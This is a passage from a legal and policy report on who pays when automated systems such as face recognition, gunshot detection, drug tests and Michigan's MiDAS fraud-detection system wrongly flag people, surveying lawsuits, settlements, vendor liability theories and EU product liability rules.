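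Gunshot alerts produce harder cases because an officer cannot visually check a sound that has already ended. Michael Williams, who is unrelated to the Detroit case, spent nearly a year in a Chicago jail on a murder charge. Prosecutors had relied partly on a ShotSpotter alert to place the fatal shot at his car. Williams said someone outside the car had fired at his passenger. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021 for lack of evidence. He sued the city and its officers the next year but did not name the company behind ShotSpotter as a defendant. His suit also challenged police stops based on the alerts.

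Someone had fired a gun, so the alert would not count as a false alarm under any of the performance formulas discussed earlier. The dispute was about what the alert proved. A system could meet every accuracy target in its contract, and the police could still misread its alerts.

### Who was sued and who paid

The table covers the face recognition cases and the Aurora stop.

| Case | Defendants | Vendor sued? | Stage or outcome | Who paid, and how much |
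|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Detroit | City, police chief, detective | No | Settled in 2024, no admission | City: $300,000 plus attorneys' fees |
| Woodruff, Detroit | City (until 2024), officer | No | Officer won in 2025; appeal planned | No damages awarded |
| Osorio, Florence, Kentucky | Detective | No | Judge refused to dismiss in 2026 | Nothing so far |
| Lipps, Fargo | City, detective | No | Filed in September 2026, seeking $10 million | Nothing so far |
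| Killinger, Reno | Officer, city | None reported | Pending | None reported |
| Dillon, Florida | Several police agencies and others | None reported | Filed in June 2026 | None reported |
| Gilliam, Aurora | City, officers | No | Settled in 2024 | City: $1.9 million |

Two payments are too few to show what a false positive typically costs. Aurora's was more than six times Detroit's, although nobody in the Aurora case spent a night in jail. Several people shared the Aurora money, a video of the children was widely seen, and much of the complaint was about how the officers behaved at the scene. The size of a payment may depend more on how officers treat people after an alert than on how wrong the alert was.

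### What "investigative lead only" policies do

Many police departments tell officers to treat a face match only as a lead. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy states that a search result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause. A template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) has a similar rule. Detroit prints the warning on every lead report.

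These policies protect people when officers follow them. If officers had needed independent evidence in Osorio's case, checking when he was at the bank might have ended the investigation before the arrest. The protection also depends on what counts as evidence. A rule that a match alone is not enough would have permitted Woodruff's arrest, because there was also a lineup, but Detroit's newer rule would have prohibited it. Detroit's policy is the strongest described here, and the city adopted it as part of a lawsuit settlement.

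A department's policy helps settle who is to blame when an officer breaks it. Osorio's complaint cites the Florence department's lead-only rule to argue that Kilmer did not investigate properly. The city could cite the same rule to argue that its policy was sound and that one detective ignored it. That defense is weaker if the city never taught its officers the rule, as Lipps alleges about Fargo.

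Breaking a department's policy does not by itself violate the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that officials do not lose qualified immunity merely because they broke a regulation. A person wrongly arrested can use the policy as evidence but usually cannot sue to enforce it. The Detroit settlement is unusual because a party to it can ask a judge to enforce the policy directly.

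Legislators can strengthen the rule. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) reviews state laws that limit police use of face recognition, some of which require more than a match for probable cause. It proposes that police obtain a warrant for the face recognition search itself. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

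Disclosure may matter as much as labeling a match as only a lead. If an officer tells the judge that police found the suspect through a face recognition search, and describes the quality of the image, the judge can take that into account and refuse the warrant. If the judge signs it anyway, the officer is much harder to accuse of misleading anyone. Detroit's requirement to attach the lead report therefore protects both the suspect and a careful officer.

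Hiding a face recognition search can also damage a prosecution. In the criminal case *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a court threw out evidence after a detective had left a face match out of a search warrant application. The NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, has filed a brief defending that decision. Relying on the match hurt the prosecution, and potentially the victim's family, whether or not the software had found the right man.

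Lead-only rules also help vendors that describe their output as a lead, because they make every arrest a human decision.

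## Whether a wrongly flagged person can sue the vendor

A wrongly flagged person can sue the vendor as well as the police, and may have good reason to. Porcha Woodruff lost her case in Detroit because she could not show that the officer lacked probable cause. Whether a company was careless is a separate question, and the immunity that protects officers does not automatically cover the companies that supply them.

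No US court appears to have ordered an AI vendor to pay damages for a wrongful arrest. The closest rulings come from New York, where judges have allowed people who said they were wrongly flagged to sue the company that supplied drug tests to the state's prisons. The tests did not use AI, but the company had sold a government agency a system that flagged people.

### Enforcing the agency's contract

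Somebody outside a contract can enforce it only as an intended beneficiary. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's Supreme Court required such a person to show that they would in fact benefit from the contract, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the parties' objectives and reasonable expectations. An employee had sued a payroll company for miscalculating her wages. She lost her contract claim because her employer had hired the company for the employer's own benefit.

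In their gunshot detection contract, the City of Sacramento and SoundThinking agreed that it is "not intended to benefit any third party" and that no third party can enforce it. Those terms make it harder for a resident to sue under the contract by arguing that the city buys gunshot detection to protect residents. Courts are also reluctant to let residents enforce ordinary city contracts. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), New York's highest court rejected a claim by the owner of a warehouse that burned down after a water company failed to supply the city's hydrants properly. The court feared that companies would owe enormous sums to people they had never dealt with.

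Winning the right to enforce the contract would not help a wrongly flagged person much. SoundThinking made no promise about the number of false alarms, and an outsider who enforces a contract is normally bound by its disclaimers and liability cap. The claim is stronger if the contract expressly gives rights to the people it affects.

### Negligence and the drug-test cases

To win a negligence suit, a person has to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, that it broke the duty, and that the breach was a substantial cause of their injury. The duty is usually the hardest to prove, because the vendor dealt only with the agency.

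New York's highest court recognized that a drug-testing laboratory can owe a duty to the person tested in *Landon v. Kroll Laboratory Specialists* (2013). Eric Landon was on probation in Orange County when a laboratory working for the county reported that he had used cannabis. He alleged that the laboratory had used a cutoff far below the recommended federal level, the equivalent of lowering a face recognition threshold. The court let him sue although his only link to the laboratory was its contract with the county. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Should Drug Testing Labs Be Liable for Faulty Results* (2013), the top courts of Pennsylvania and Kansas had also recognized such claims, in cases where somebody lost a job because of a false positive.

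The most detailed recent ruling is *Wills v. Microgenics Corporation* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. Ruben Wills, a former New York City Council member, was in prison for a conviction that an appeals court later reversed. Shortly before his scheduled parole, a Microgenics test came back positive for buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction. Wills said he had not taken any. Staff ran the same test again, got the same result and disciplined him. He left prison three days later than he would have on the early parole he was seeking.

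The package insert told users to confirm every positive result with a different chemical method. There was no evidence that Microgenics had mentioned this when it trained prison staff, and it had approved their policy of running the same test twice. In August 2025, Judge Brian Cogan rejected the company's main arguments for ending the case without a trial:

- **It owed Wills nothing.** Cogan found a duty because the company was in the best position to prevent false positives. It had trained the staff, and one of its employees had supervised Wills's test.
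- **The test was 98% accurate.** Cogan replied that the issue was whether the company had followed professional standards, which might require a confirmatory test however accurate the first one was.
- **Prison officials chose the punishment.** Punishment was a foreseeable result of a positive test, and the company had even agreed to testify at disciplinary hearings.
- **Wills had no physical injury.** Losing three days of freedom was enough.

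Even if the 98% figure is correct, many of the test's positives could be wrong. Suppose the test detects 98% of samples that contain the drug and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and that 50 of 1,000 prisoners have taken the drug. It would flag 49 prisoners who had taken it and 19 who had not, so about 28% of its positives would be wrong. Repeating the test would not correct an error caused by a harmless substance in the sample, because the substance would probably react the same way.

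Cogan left for trial whether Wills's result was false and whether the vendor, Microgenics, had been negligent. But he ruled for the one prison official still in the case, because she had not taken part in the decision that Wills was challenging.

An earlier case against the same company shows that a vendor's promises to an agency can help an outsider sue. In *Steele-Warrick v. Microgenics Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2021), a woman said she spent 11 days confined to a cell because of a false positive, and she sought to represent thousands of other prisoners. According to the New York State Inspector General (2022), the consequences of a positive test included lost family visits and missed parole interviews. The prison system eventually reversed every 2019 punishment based on the tests, ended the contract and sued the company.

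Magistrate Judge Vera Scanlon refused to dismiss the woman's suit, partly because Microgenics had agreed to hold the state harmless for claims arising from its work. She reasoned that this agreement showed the parties had foreseen the risk to the people tested, which was a sign, though not a decisive one, that the company owed them a duty. On that reasoning, New Haven's broad indemnity from SoundThinking would help an injured resident sue the company, but Flock's narrow indemnity in Collin County would not help a driver sue Flock.

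### How far the drug-test reasoning extends to AI

The facts that mattered in Wills's case are only partly present in the AI contracts discussed earlier:

| | Drug tests, New York prisons | Gunshot alerts, Sacramento | Face searches, North Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the flag | Prison staff, with a company employee supervising | A company reviewer, after software filters the sounds | A police user, from the software's results |
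| What the vendor tells users about checking | The insert requires confirmation, but there is no evidence that the training did | The automatic report on each shot is mainly an investigative aid | Users must independently verify every result |
| Accepted way to confirm a flag | A different chemical test | No single test; police look for casings, witnesses or video | No single test; ordinary investigation |
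| Who might be harmed | The person tested | Anyone near the location | Anyone whose photo is in the database |

The case for a duty looks strongest against SoundThinking, whose employee decides whether to send each alert. Clearview could argue that the police user chose the face and ignored an instruction to verify it. Microgenics had a similar instruction in its insert, but Cogan treated it as evidence of the standard the company should have taught. A vendor would be in a better position if its training and sales staff took the verification rule seriously.

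The lack of an accepted confirmatory test is a problem for plaintiffs. In 2016, New York's highest court limited *Landon* to failures that affect the scientific integrity of the testing process. Without a recognized professional standard for classifying gunshots, a plaintiff would need an expert witness to persuade the court that one exists.

Whether an officer's decision breaks the chain of causation depends on the facts. A vendor that markets fast alerts to police would struggle to argue that a police response was unforeseeable. But Woodruff's arrest also depended on a witness and several officials, and a jury might think the software had become a minor cause by then. In many states, people who give the police honest but mistaken information are not liable for the resulting arrest, and a vendor could claim the same protection. The plaintiff could answer that a vendor differs from a witness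 because it sells its information by subscription.

Some states reject the duty. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1995 that a laboratory had no duty to warn that certain substances could cause a positive result. It went further in *Houston Area Safety Council v. Mendez* (2023), ruling that companies an employer hires to collect and test workers' samples owe those workers no duty of care. A driver wrongly stopped in Collin County would therefore have more difficulty suing the vendor.

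If a negligence claim succeeds, the vendor cannot rely on the liability cap in its contract with the agency, because the person harmed never agreed to it.

### Is a match score a product?

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that the item counts as a product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. For a design defect, many states also require evidence that a safer, practical design was available.

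Product liability law is hard to apply to software, because courts have traditionally defined a product as a tangible object. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over New Jersey's pretrial risk score after a man released under the system allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under state law, because it was information and guidance for judges and its creator did not distribute it commercially. An AI vendor does sell its software, so only the first reason applies to it.

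Other decisions favor plaintiffs. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots rely on them much as they rely on instruments. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. A license plate reader's misreading of a 3 as a 7 is more like an instrument error than an expression of ideas.

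A defect is also hard to prove. Every threshold produces some errors, so one false positive is not enough to prove that the design was bad. A pattern of errors is better evidence. In the British laboratory test described earlier, the software returned false matches far more often for Black women than for white women at a threshold of 0.80. A plaintiff could argue that a higher threshold was a safer design, but the vendor would answer that the police chose the setting.

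Product liability law also mainly covers physical injury and property damage, while a false alarm often causes fear or loss of liberty. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes a couple in Sherwood, Arkansas, whom officers held at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread their plate, while their six-week-old baby was alone in the back of the car. A court might not count that as an injury under product liability law.

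Omnilert's software looks for guns in school camera footage. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, a survivor of a Nashville school shooting sued the company in May 2026 because the system had not issued an alert before the gunfire began. Omnilert says the gunman was too far from the cameras. The AI Incident Database's *Taki Allen* page describes a false alarm in October 2025, when armed police reportedly detained a student in Baltimore County, Maryland, after the system allegedly mistook an empty chip bag for a gun. Product law was built for injuries like being shot after the system misses a gun, so the student might need a different claim.

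### The government contractor defense

A vendor sued for negligence or a defective product might reply that it built what the government ordered. The Supreme Court accepted this defense in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the copilot drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, against the water pressure. The Court held that state law cannot make a military contractor liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

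1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The defense does not fit most commercial AI. The Court gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number, and said that the government would then have no significant interest in how the hatch opened. A police department that subscribes to a face recognition service is in much the same position. Vendors would have a better argument if a federal agency had studied the error rates and ordered a particular threshold. Even then, a vendor that withheld evidence of false positives from the agency would fail the third condition.

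*Boyle* also rests on the federal government's special interests. Courts disagree about whether contractors for states and cities can use its defense, so a company that sells to Sacramento might have to find a similar one in state law.

In *Steele-Warrick*, Microgenics similarly argued that the prison system had known for nearly 40 years that manufacturers recommended confirmatory tests, and had chosen not to use them for prisoners, although it did for parolees and its own employees. Scanlon declined to dismiss the case on this ground, partly because the company had allegedly promised a system that was "substantially uninterrupted or error-free in operation". Such a promise makes it harder for a vendor to argue that its customer knew the results could be wrong.

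### Treating the vendor as part of the government

Section 1983, the civil rights statute used to sue police officers, also allows suits against private companies that act with the authority of the state. The company usually has to perform a function that traditionally only governments perform, or act jointly with officials, so a government contract alone is not enough. Ordinary carelessness does not violate the Constitution, and most courts also require that a company policy or custom caused the violation.

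Microgenics has lost early rulings on this issue too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Steele-Warrick v. Microgenics* reports that in January 2024 the court again found that the company could be liable, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that it performed a public function. The court had dismissed their claims of cruel and unusual punishment in 2023. It kept the due process claims, which alleged that the company was deliberately indifferent to whether its tests were reliable enough to be the only basis for discipline. The case was unresolved as of March 2024.

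Prison discipline is clearly a government function, but classifying sounds or ranking photographs may not be. A claim against an AI vendor would be strongest if the vendor's staff effectively made the accusation or changed a result at an officer's request, and weak if the vendor only licensed software. Plaintiffs who can show that the vendor was a government actor may recover attorneys' fees, and private companies usually cannot claim qualified immunity. People in Michigan sued companies that worked on the state's unemployment-fraud system under the same statute, Section 1983.

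### Consumer, privacy and discrimination laws

Consumer protection laws prohibit deceptive sales practices, but the vendor's customer is the agency, not the person flagged. The court in *Steele-Warrick* still allowed prisoners to bring a claim under New York's consumer law because they had alleged a direct injury to themselves. SoundThinking's contract with Sacramento describes its services as "not consumer goods". That label does not bind people outside the contract, but it would help the company argue that consumer protection law does not apply. California's unfair competition law is less useful for a wrongful arrest, since private plaintiffs must have lost money or property and cannot recover ordinary damages.

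Privacy laws usually penalize collecting or sharing data, whether or not the system makes a mistake. Illinois lets people sue private companies that collect face scans without written consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, but exempts contractors while they work for a state agency or local government. Clearview still faced claims under this and other laws over its collection of online photographs. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the case a 23% stake in the company's value. Someone the police had wrongly arrested was entitled to no more of that money than anyone else whose face was in the database.

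California's license plate reader law requires operators to publish a policy that describes how they will keep the data accurate and correct errors, and anyone harmed by a violation can claim at least $2,500. In *Javorsky v. Flock Group* (2026), drivers sued Flock under this law and also alleged negligence and invasion of privacy. By April, the case was in federal court with ten named plaintiffs. The case is about privacy rather than misread plates, but a ruling on whether Flock counts as an operator would affect whether wrongly stopped drivers can sue it under the same law.

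The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest to penalizing false positives directly. It requires companies that sell consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. The credit bureau TransUnion flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names matched names on a government list. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose false alerts had gone to businesses could sue, but the other 6,332 class members could not. The act covers reports used for purposes such as credit and employment, so a police lead would normally fall outside it.

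In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used the software, and in 2025 let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. As in the drug-test cases, the court focused on the work the customer had handed over to the vendor.

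### Secrecy and proof

A plaintiff usually needs specific facts about what went wrong before a judge will order the vendor to hand over documents. Many people cannot reach that stage, especially without a lawyer. A federal judge in western New York dismissed a prisoner's suit against Microgenics over the same tests because his allegations were too vague. Two people who represented themselves sued another laboratory, saying its cocaine tests were wrong, and in 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit.

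Fergusson found that vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to withhold information about their systems, even when disclosure could reduce harm. Sacramento's contract with SoundThinking treats the manuals and the data behind alerts as trade secrets. It also keeps its own price and terms confidential unless the law requires otherwise. Sacramento published them for its council vote, but a resident of a city that approved such a contract privately might not know what the vendor had promised.

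Lawsuits can overcome some of this secrecy. Sacramento may disclose confidential material under a court order, but it must first notify SoundThinking so the company can ask for protection. In *Steele-Warrick*, Microgenics gave the court its contract with the prison system, and Scanlon relied on the promises in it. She also refused to let the parties mark evidence for lawyers' eyes only, because the plaintiff's lawyers needed to discuss it with their client.

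Public records laws can also help. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records That Can Be Requested* describes a Washington State ruling that would let a driver compare a camera's photograph with the plate number in the alert. Elsewhere, people may have to sue for the data. Mealey's *Defendant In Murder Case Says Law Enforcement Unfairly Using Flock Surveillance* (2026) reports that a murder defendant in California sued Flock and two officials, accusing them of withholding relevant data from the criminal court.

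### The European Union's new product liability rules

European Union legislation has settled some of the questions that US courts are still deciding. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to that person, and a mistake by someone else, such as a police officer, does not reduce that liability.

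The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

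The directive does not include wrongful arrest among the harms it compensates. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that purely economic losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving such harms, but in 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

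Suppose police in an EU country arrest two people because the same defective software returned false matches. Officers break one person's wrist, and she misses a month of work while it heals. She could claim for the injury and the lost wages under the directive. The other person suffers no physical or psychological injury but spends a month in jail and loses the same wages. He would have to rely on national law or sue the police.

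## Benefit and fraud-detection systems that accused the wrong people

People falsely accused of benefit fraud usually lose money rather than their liberty. These accusations also leave better records than wrongful arrests, because an agency that demands repayment or refuses a benefit has to issue a decision, which the person can appeal. Auditors and judges can later count how many of those decisions were wrong.

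Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made tens of thousands of false fraud accusations between October 2013 and August 2015. The people it accused paid first, through penalties, seized tax refunds and deductions from their wages. The state later paid out about $41 million in refunds and a settlement. Two companies that had worked on the agency's fraud-detection system paid $180,000.

### How MiDAS found fraud

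The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared what unemployed people had reported about their income with employers' records. It followed fixed rules, and David Lawson, the federal judge in the main suit against its vendors, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His December 2020 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes the process:

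1. When the records did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
2. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, the system recorded intentional fraud. Some answers had the same result, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
3. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
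4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the system added interest and intercepted their tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to judge it.

Many of the mismatches arose because employers often reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Averaging would assign her $400 a week for all 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden $400 in each week of her claim, even though she had reported her income correctly. According to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier appeal in the same suit, MiDAS automatically found fraud if somebody reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had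 earned some.

The state also ran the system on claims up to six years old, so people received questions about benefits they had long stopped collecting. Patti Jo Cahoo's claim had ended ten months before MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer, and the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, although she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

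The penalties led to further losses. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt or still failed credit checks years later.

Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a US Department of Labor official warned her that automated systems were not allowed to make fraud determinations. She disputed this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in its 2021 ruling, but the department formally found a violation that November. The agency committed to the change in a settlement it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan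 law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

### What the 93% error rate measures

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review. In 2016 Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). After the result became public, Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of every case.

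The full review produced a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 15% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 56% |
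| All | 62,784 | 70% | About 30% |

If the first 22,427 cases were all computer-only findings, as the agency's statements suggest, about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. So the 93% figure is accurate for the first batch but too high for the whole period.

Findings were more reliable when investigators were involved, but 44% of their cases were still wrong. One reason may be that staff used the same decision rules as the computer, including one that treated a failure to respond as fraud. Requiring human review does little to prevent errors if reviewers must apply the rule that caused them.

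The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most cases where it reversed a fraud finding, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to cheat. These cases are still false positives, because the accusation was fraud. Others were closer to the unconfirmed gunshot alerts in New York. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in cases involving staff to the averaging of quarterly wages. The agency reversed those findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of the people may have hidden earnings, but the agency could not prove it. Michigan's review therefore counted an accusation as wrong unless the agency could support it. This is the reverse of SoundThinking's convention for alerts, and it is fairer when the result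 is a penalty.

The review's figures also explain why published accounts disagree about whether MiDAS wrongly accused 34,000 or 40,000 people. Kim and Kesari use both numbers. The lower one matches the 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings that were wrong, but it counts findings rather than people. Adding the investigators' errors brings the total to 43,928 wrong findings, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), but some people had more than one. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) refers to nearly 40,000 residents, so 40,000 is the better estimate.

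### Records and appeals

Nobody could produce a table like the agency's for face recognition arrests, because a police force that searches for a face may keep no record of why a reviewer picked one candidate. MiDAS recorded each stage of a case and used the word "batch" to mark those the computer had changed. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, the entries show that the computer went from an open question to a closed fraud finding within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

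Appeals also gave an early measure of the errors. According to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in February 2016 that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so that figure alone could not show how often MiDAS was wrong. The later review confirmed that wrongful accusations extended far beyond the people who had appealed.

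Appeals revealed the errors but corrected few of them. They resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the other 93% stood until the agency reviewed them. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal deadline, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Those who did appeal faced a long wait. The backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and a lawyer described claimants taking time off work for hearings that ended in dismissal.

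An unemployment agency also has a financial incentive that the police usually lack, because a false fraud finding can bring in money, while a false gunshot alert wastes officers' time. Michigan's penalty and interest fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and lawmakers took $10 million of it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Some of the money came from people who had committed fraud, so the growth does not measure the errors, but it did give the state less reason to notice them quickly.

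### What the vendors did, and for how much

FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, agreed in August 2011 to adapt its commercial product for the agency. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, managed the project. The agency decided what counted as fraud, and FAST programmed the rules.

CSG recommended averaging a person's earnings when neither they nor the employer supplied usable figures, and it urged the agency to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But it also recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire make clear that a reply was required. The agency automated the decisions anyway, and its new form did not warn people that not replying would lead to a fraud finding.

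This division of work would have made it hard for Michigan to recover its losses through the contract. FAST's warranty covered support after the launch, to make sure the system continued to "do what it's expected to do". The system did what the agency expected, so the wrong accusations were not obviously a breach. The state would have needed a separate promise about how many accusations would survive review, and FAST could reasonably have refused to make one because it did not write the rules.

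Accounts of the price also differ. Press reports at the time of the 2017 settlement, such as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, gave $47 million, while Kim and Kesari give both $47 million and $52 million. The state paid FAST more than $51 million between 2011 and July 2020, according to Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*. Most likely, the lower figure is the original price and the higher one includes later work, such as maintenance. Neither figure appears to include payments to CSG. A January 2014 record from the Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget added $4.4 million to CSG's contract, apparently bringing it to $18.4 million. Together, the two companies received roughly $70 million.

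### Who paid the people accused

| Payment | Amount | Who paid | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds after the review | $20.8 million | The unemployment trust fund and the penalty fund | People whose findings the agency reversed |
| *Bauserman* settlement, 2024 | $20 million | The state budget | About 3,000 people |
| *Cahoo* settlement, 2024 | $180,000 | FAST and CSG | Four people |

The refunds came partly from a fund of penalties that people had paid, and partly from a trust fund that employers finance through payroll taxes. Many of the accused were owed no refund because the agency had never collected money from them. Of the cases with staff involvement that the agency had reversed by May 2017, it owed a refund in only 13%. House Democrats complained that the refunds did not cover costs such as late fees and court expenses.

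*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was meant to cover some of those further losses. Claimants sued the agency in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek money from the state for violating their rights under the state constitution. Lawmakers set aside $20 million for a settlement that September, and a judge approved it in January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The settlement averages about $6,700 per class member before legal fees, and Carr reports that members would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them. But the class included fewer than one in ten of the people wrongly accused. An earlier ruling in the case had enforced a short deadline for notifying the state of a claim, which probably excluded many of the others.

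The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* tried to make the vendors contribute, suing three contractors and 19 agency employees in 2017 under Section 1983, the civil rights statute. FAST and CSG argued that they were private companies and had not caused the harm. Lawson rejected both arguments in January 2022, in another ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The companies' staff had worked alongside state employees, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager, so the plaintiffs could sue the companies as part of the government. Lawson also cited FAST's warranty, which gave the state little protection against false accusations, as evidence that the company had helped keep a potentially unlawful policy running. This helped the plaintiffs keep their case alive.

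The vendors had already won a more valuable ruling when Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, which left four individual claims. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit gave the last two agency supervisors qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The court reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had lost no benefits they were still receiving, and that they had been sent notices and could have appealed before the state took any money. The right of appeal, which makes errors easier to count, therefore also protected the officials responsible for them.

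That left FAST and CSG, which settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The payment works out to $45,000 per plaintiff. FAST's lawyers said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company was not responsible for any of the alleged harm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, while the plaintiffs' lawyers said their clients were pleased. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided how much of the blame the vendors deserved. The vendors' share of the money in the table is less than half of one percent.

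### The replacement contract

Michigan had difficulty changing MiDAS even after the scandal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that the aging system and its dependence on the vendor limited its ability to make necessary changes. The agency had already chosen the consulting firm Deloitte to replace the system for more than $78 million over ten years, nearly twice what all the wrongly accused people received. In *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system* (2022), the agency said the new system would be fully operational in 2025 and would include "robust and comprehensive" fraud detection.

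Kim and Kesari found that neither the MiDAS contract nor Deloitte's included meaningful terms on independent performance audits or algorithmic transparency. Fergusson reports that Deloitte's product relies on proprietary code and can reject some applications without human review. Michigan's ban on computer-only fraud findings should prevent a repeat of the automatic accusations, but it does not cover every mistaken refusal of benefits.

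### Medicaid systems that refuse eligible people

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which US states run with federal money. Its eligibility software can make a different kind of false positive by marking an eligible person as ineligible. The person may then lose medical care while they appeal, and correcting the error later does not undo a missed treatment.

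Deloitte has the largest role in this market. A 2024 KFF Health News investigation found that 25 states had awarded it contracts for eligibility systems. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge ruled that Tennessee's Medicaid agency, which uses a Deloitte system, had unlawfully ended people's coverage, in part because it had not considered every category under which they might qualify. The judge wrote that people should not need luck or zealous lawyers to get benefits the law gives them. The defendant was the agency's director, and Deloitte was not a party to the case.

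Who pays to correct such a system depends largely on whether the contract treats the problem as a defect or a change. A vendor normally repairs a defect at its own expense, because the software does not meet the agreed specification. If the software meets a specification that was wrong or incomplete, the repair is a change, and the state pays. The agency has often approved the faulty rule, as with MiDAS, and that approval helps the vendor argue that the repair is a change. KFF Health News reported that fixes to Deloitte's systems could cost millions of dollars and take years.

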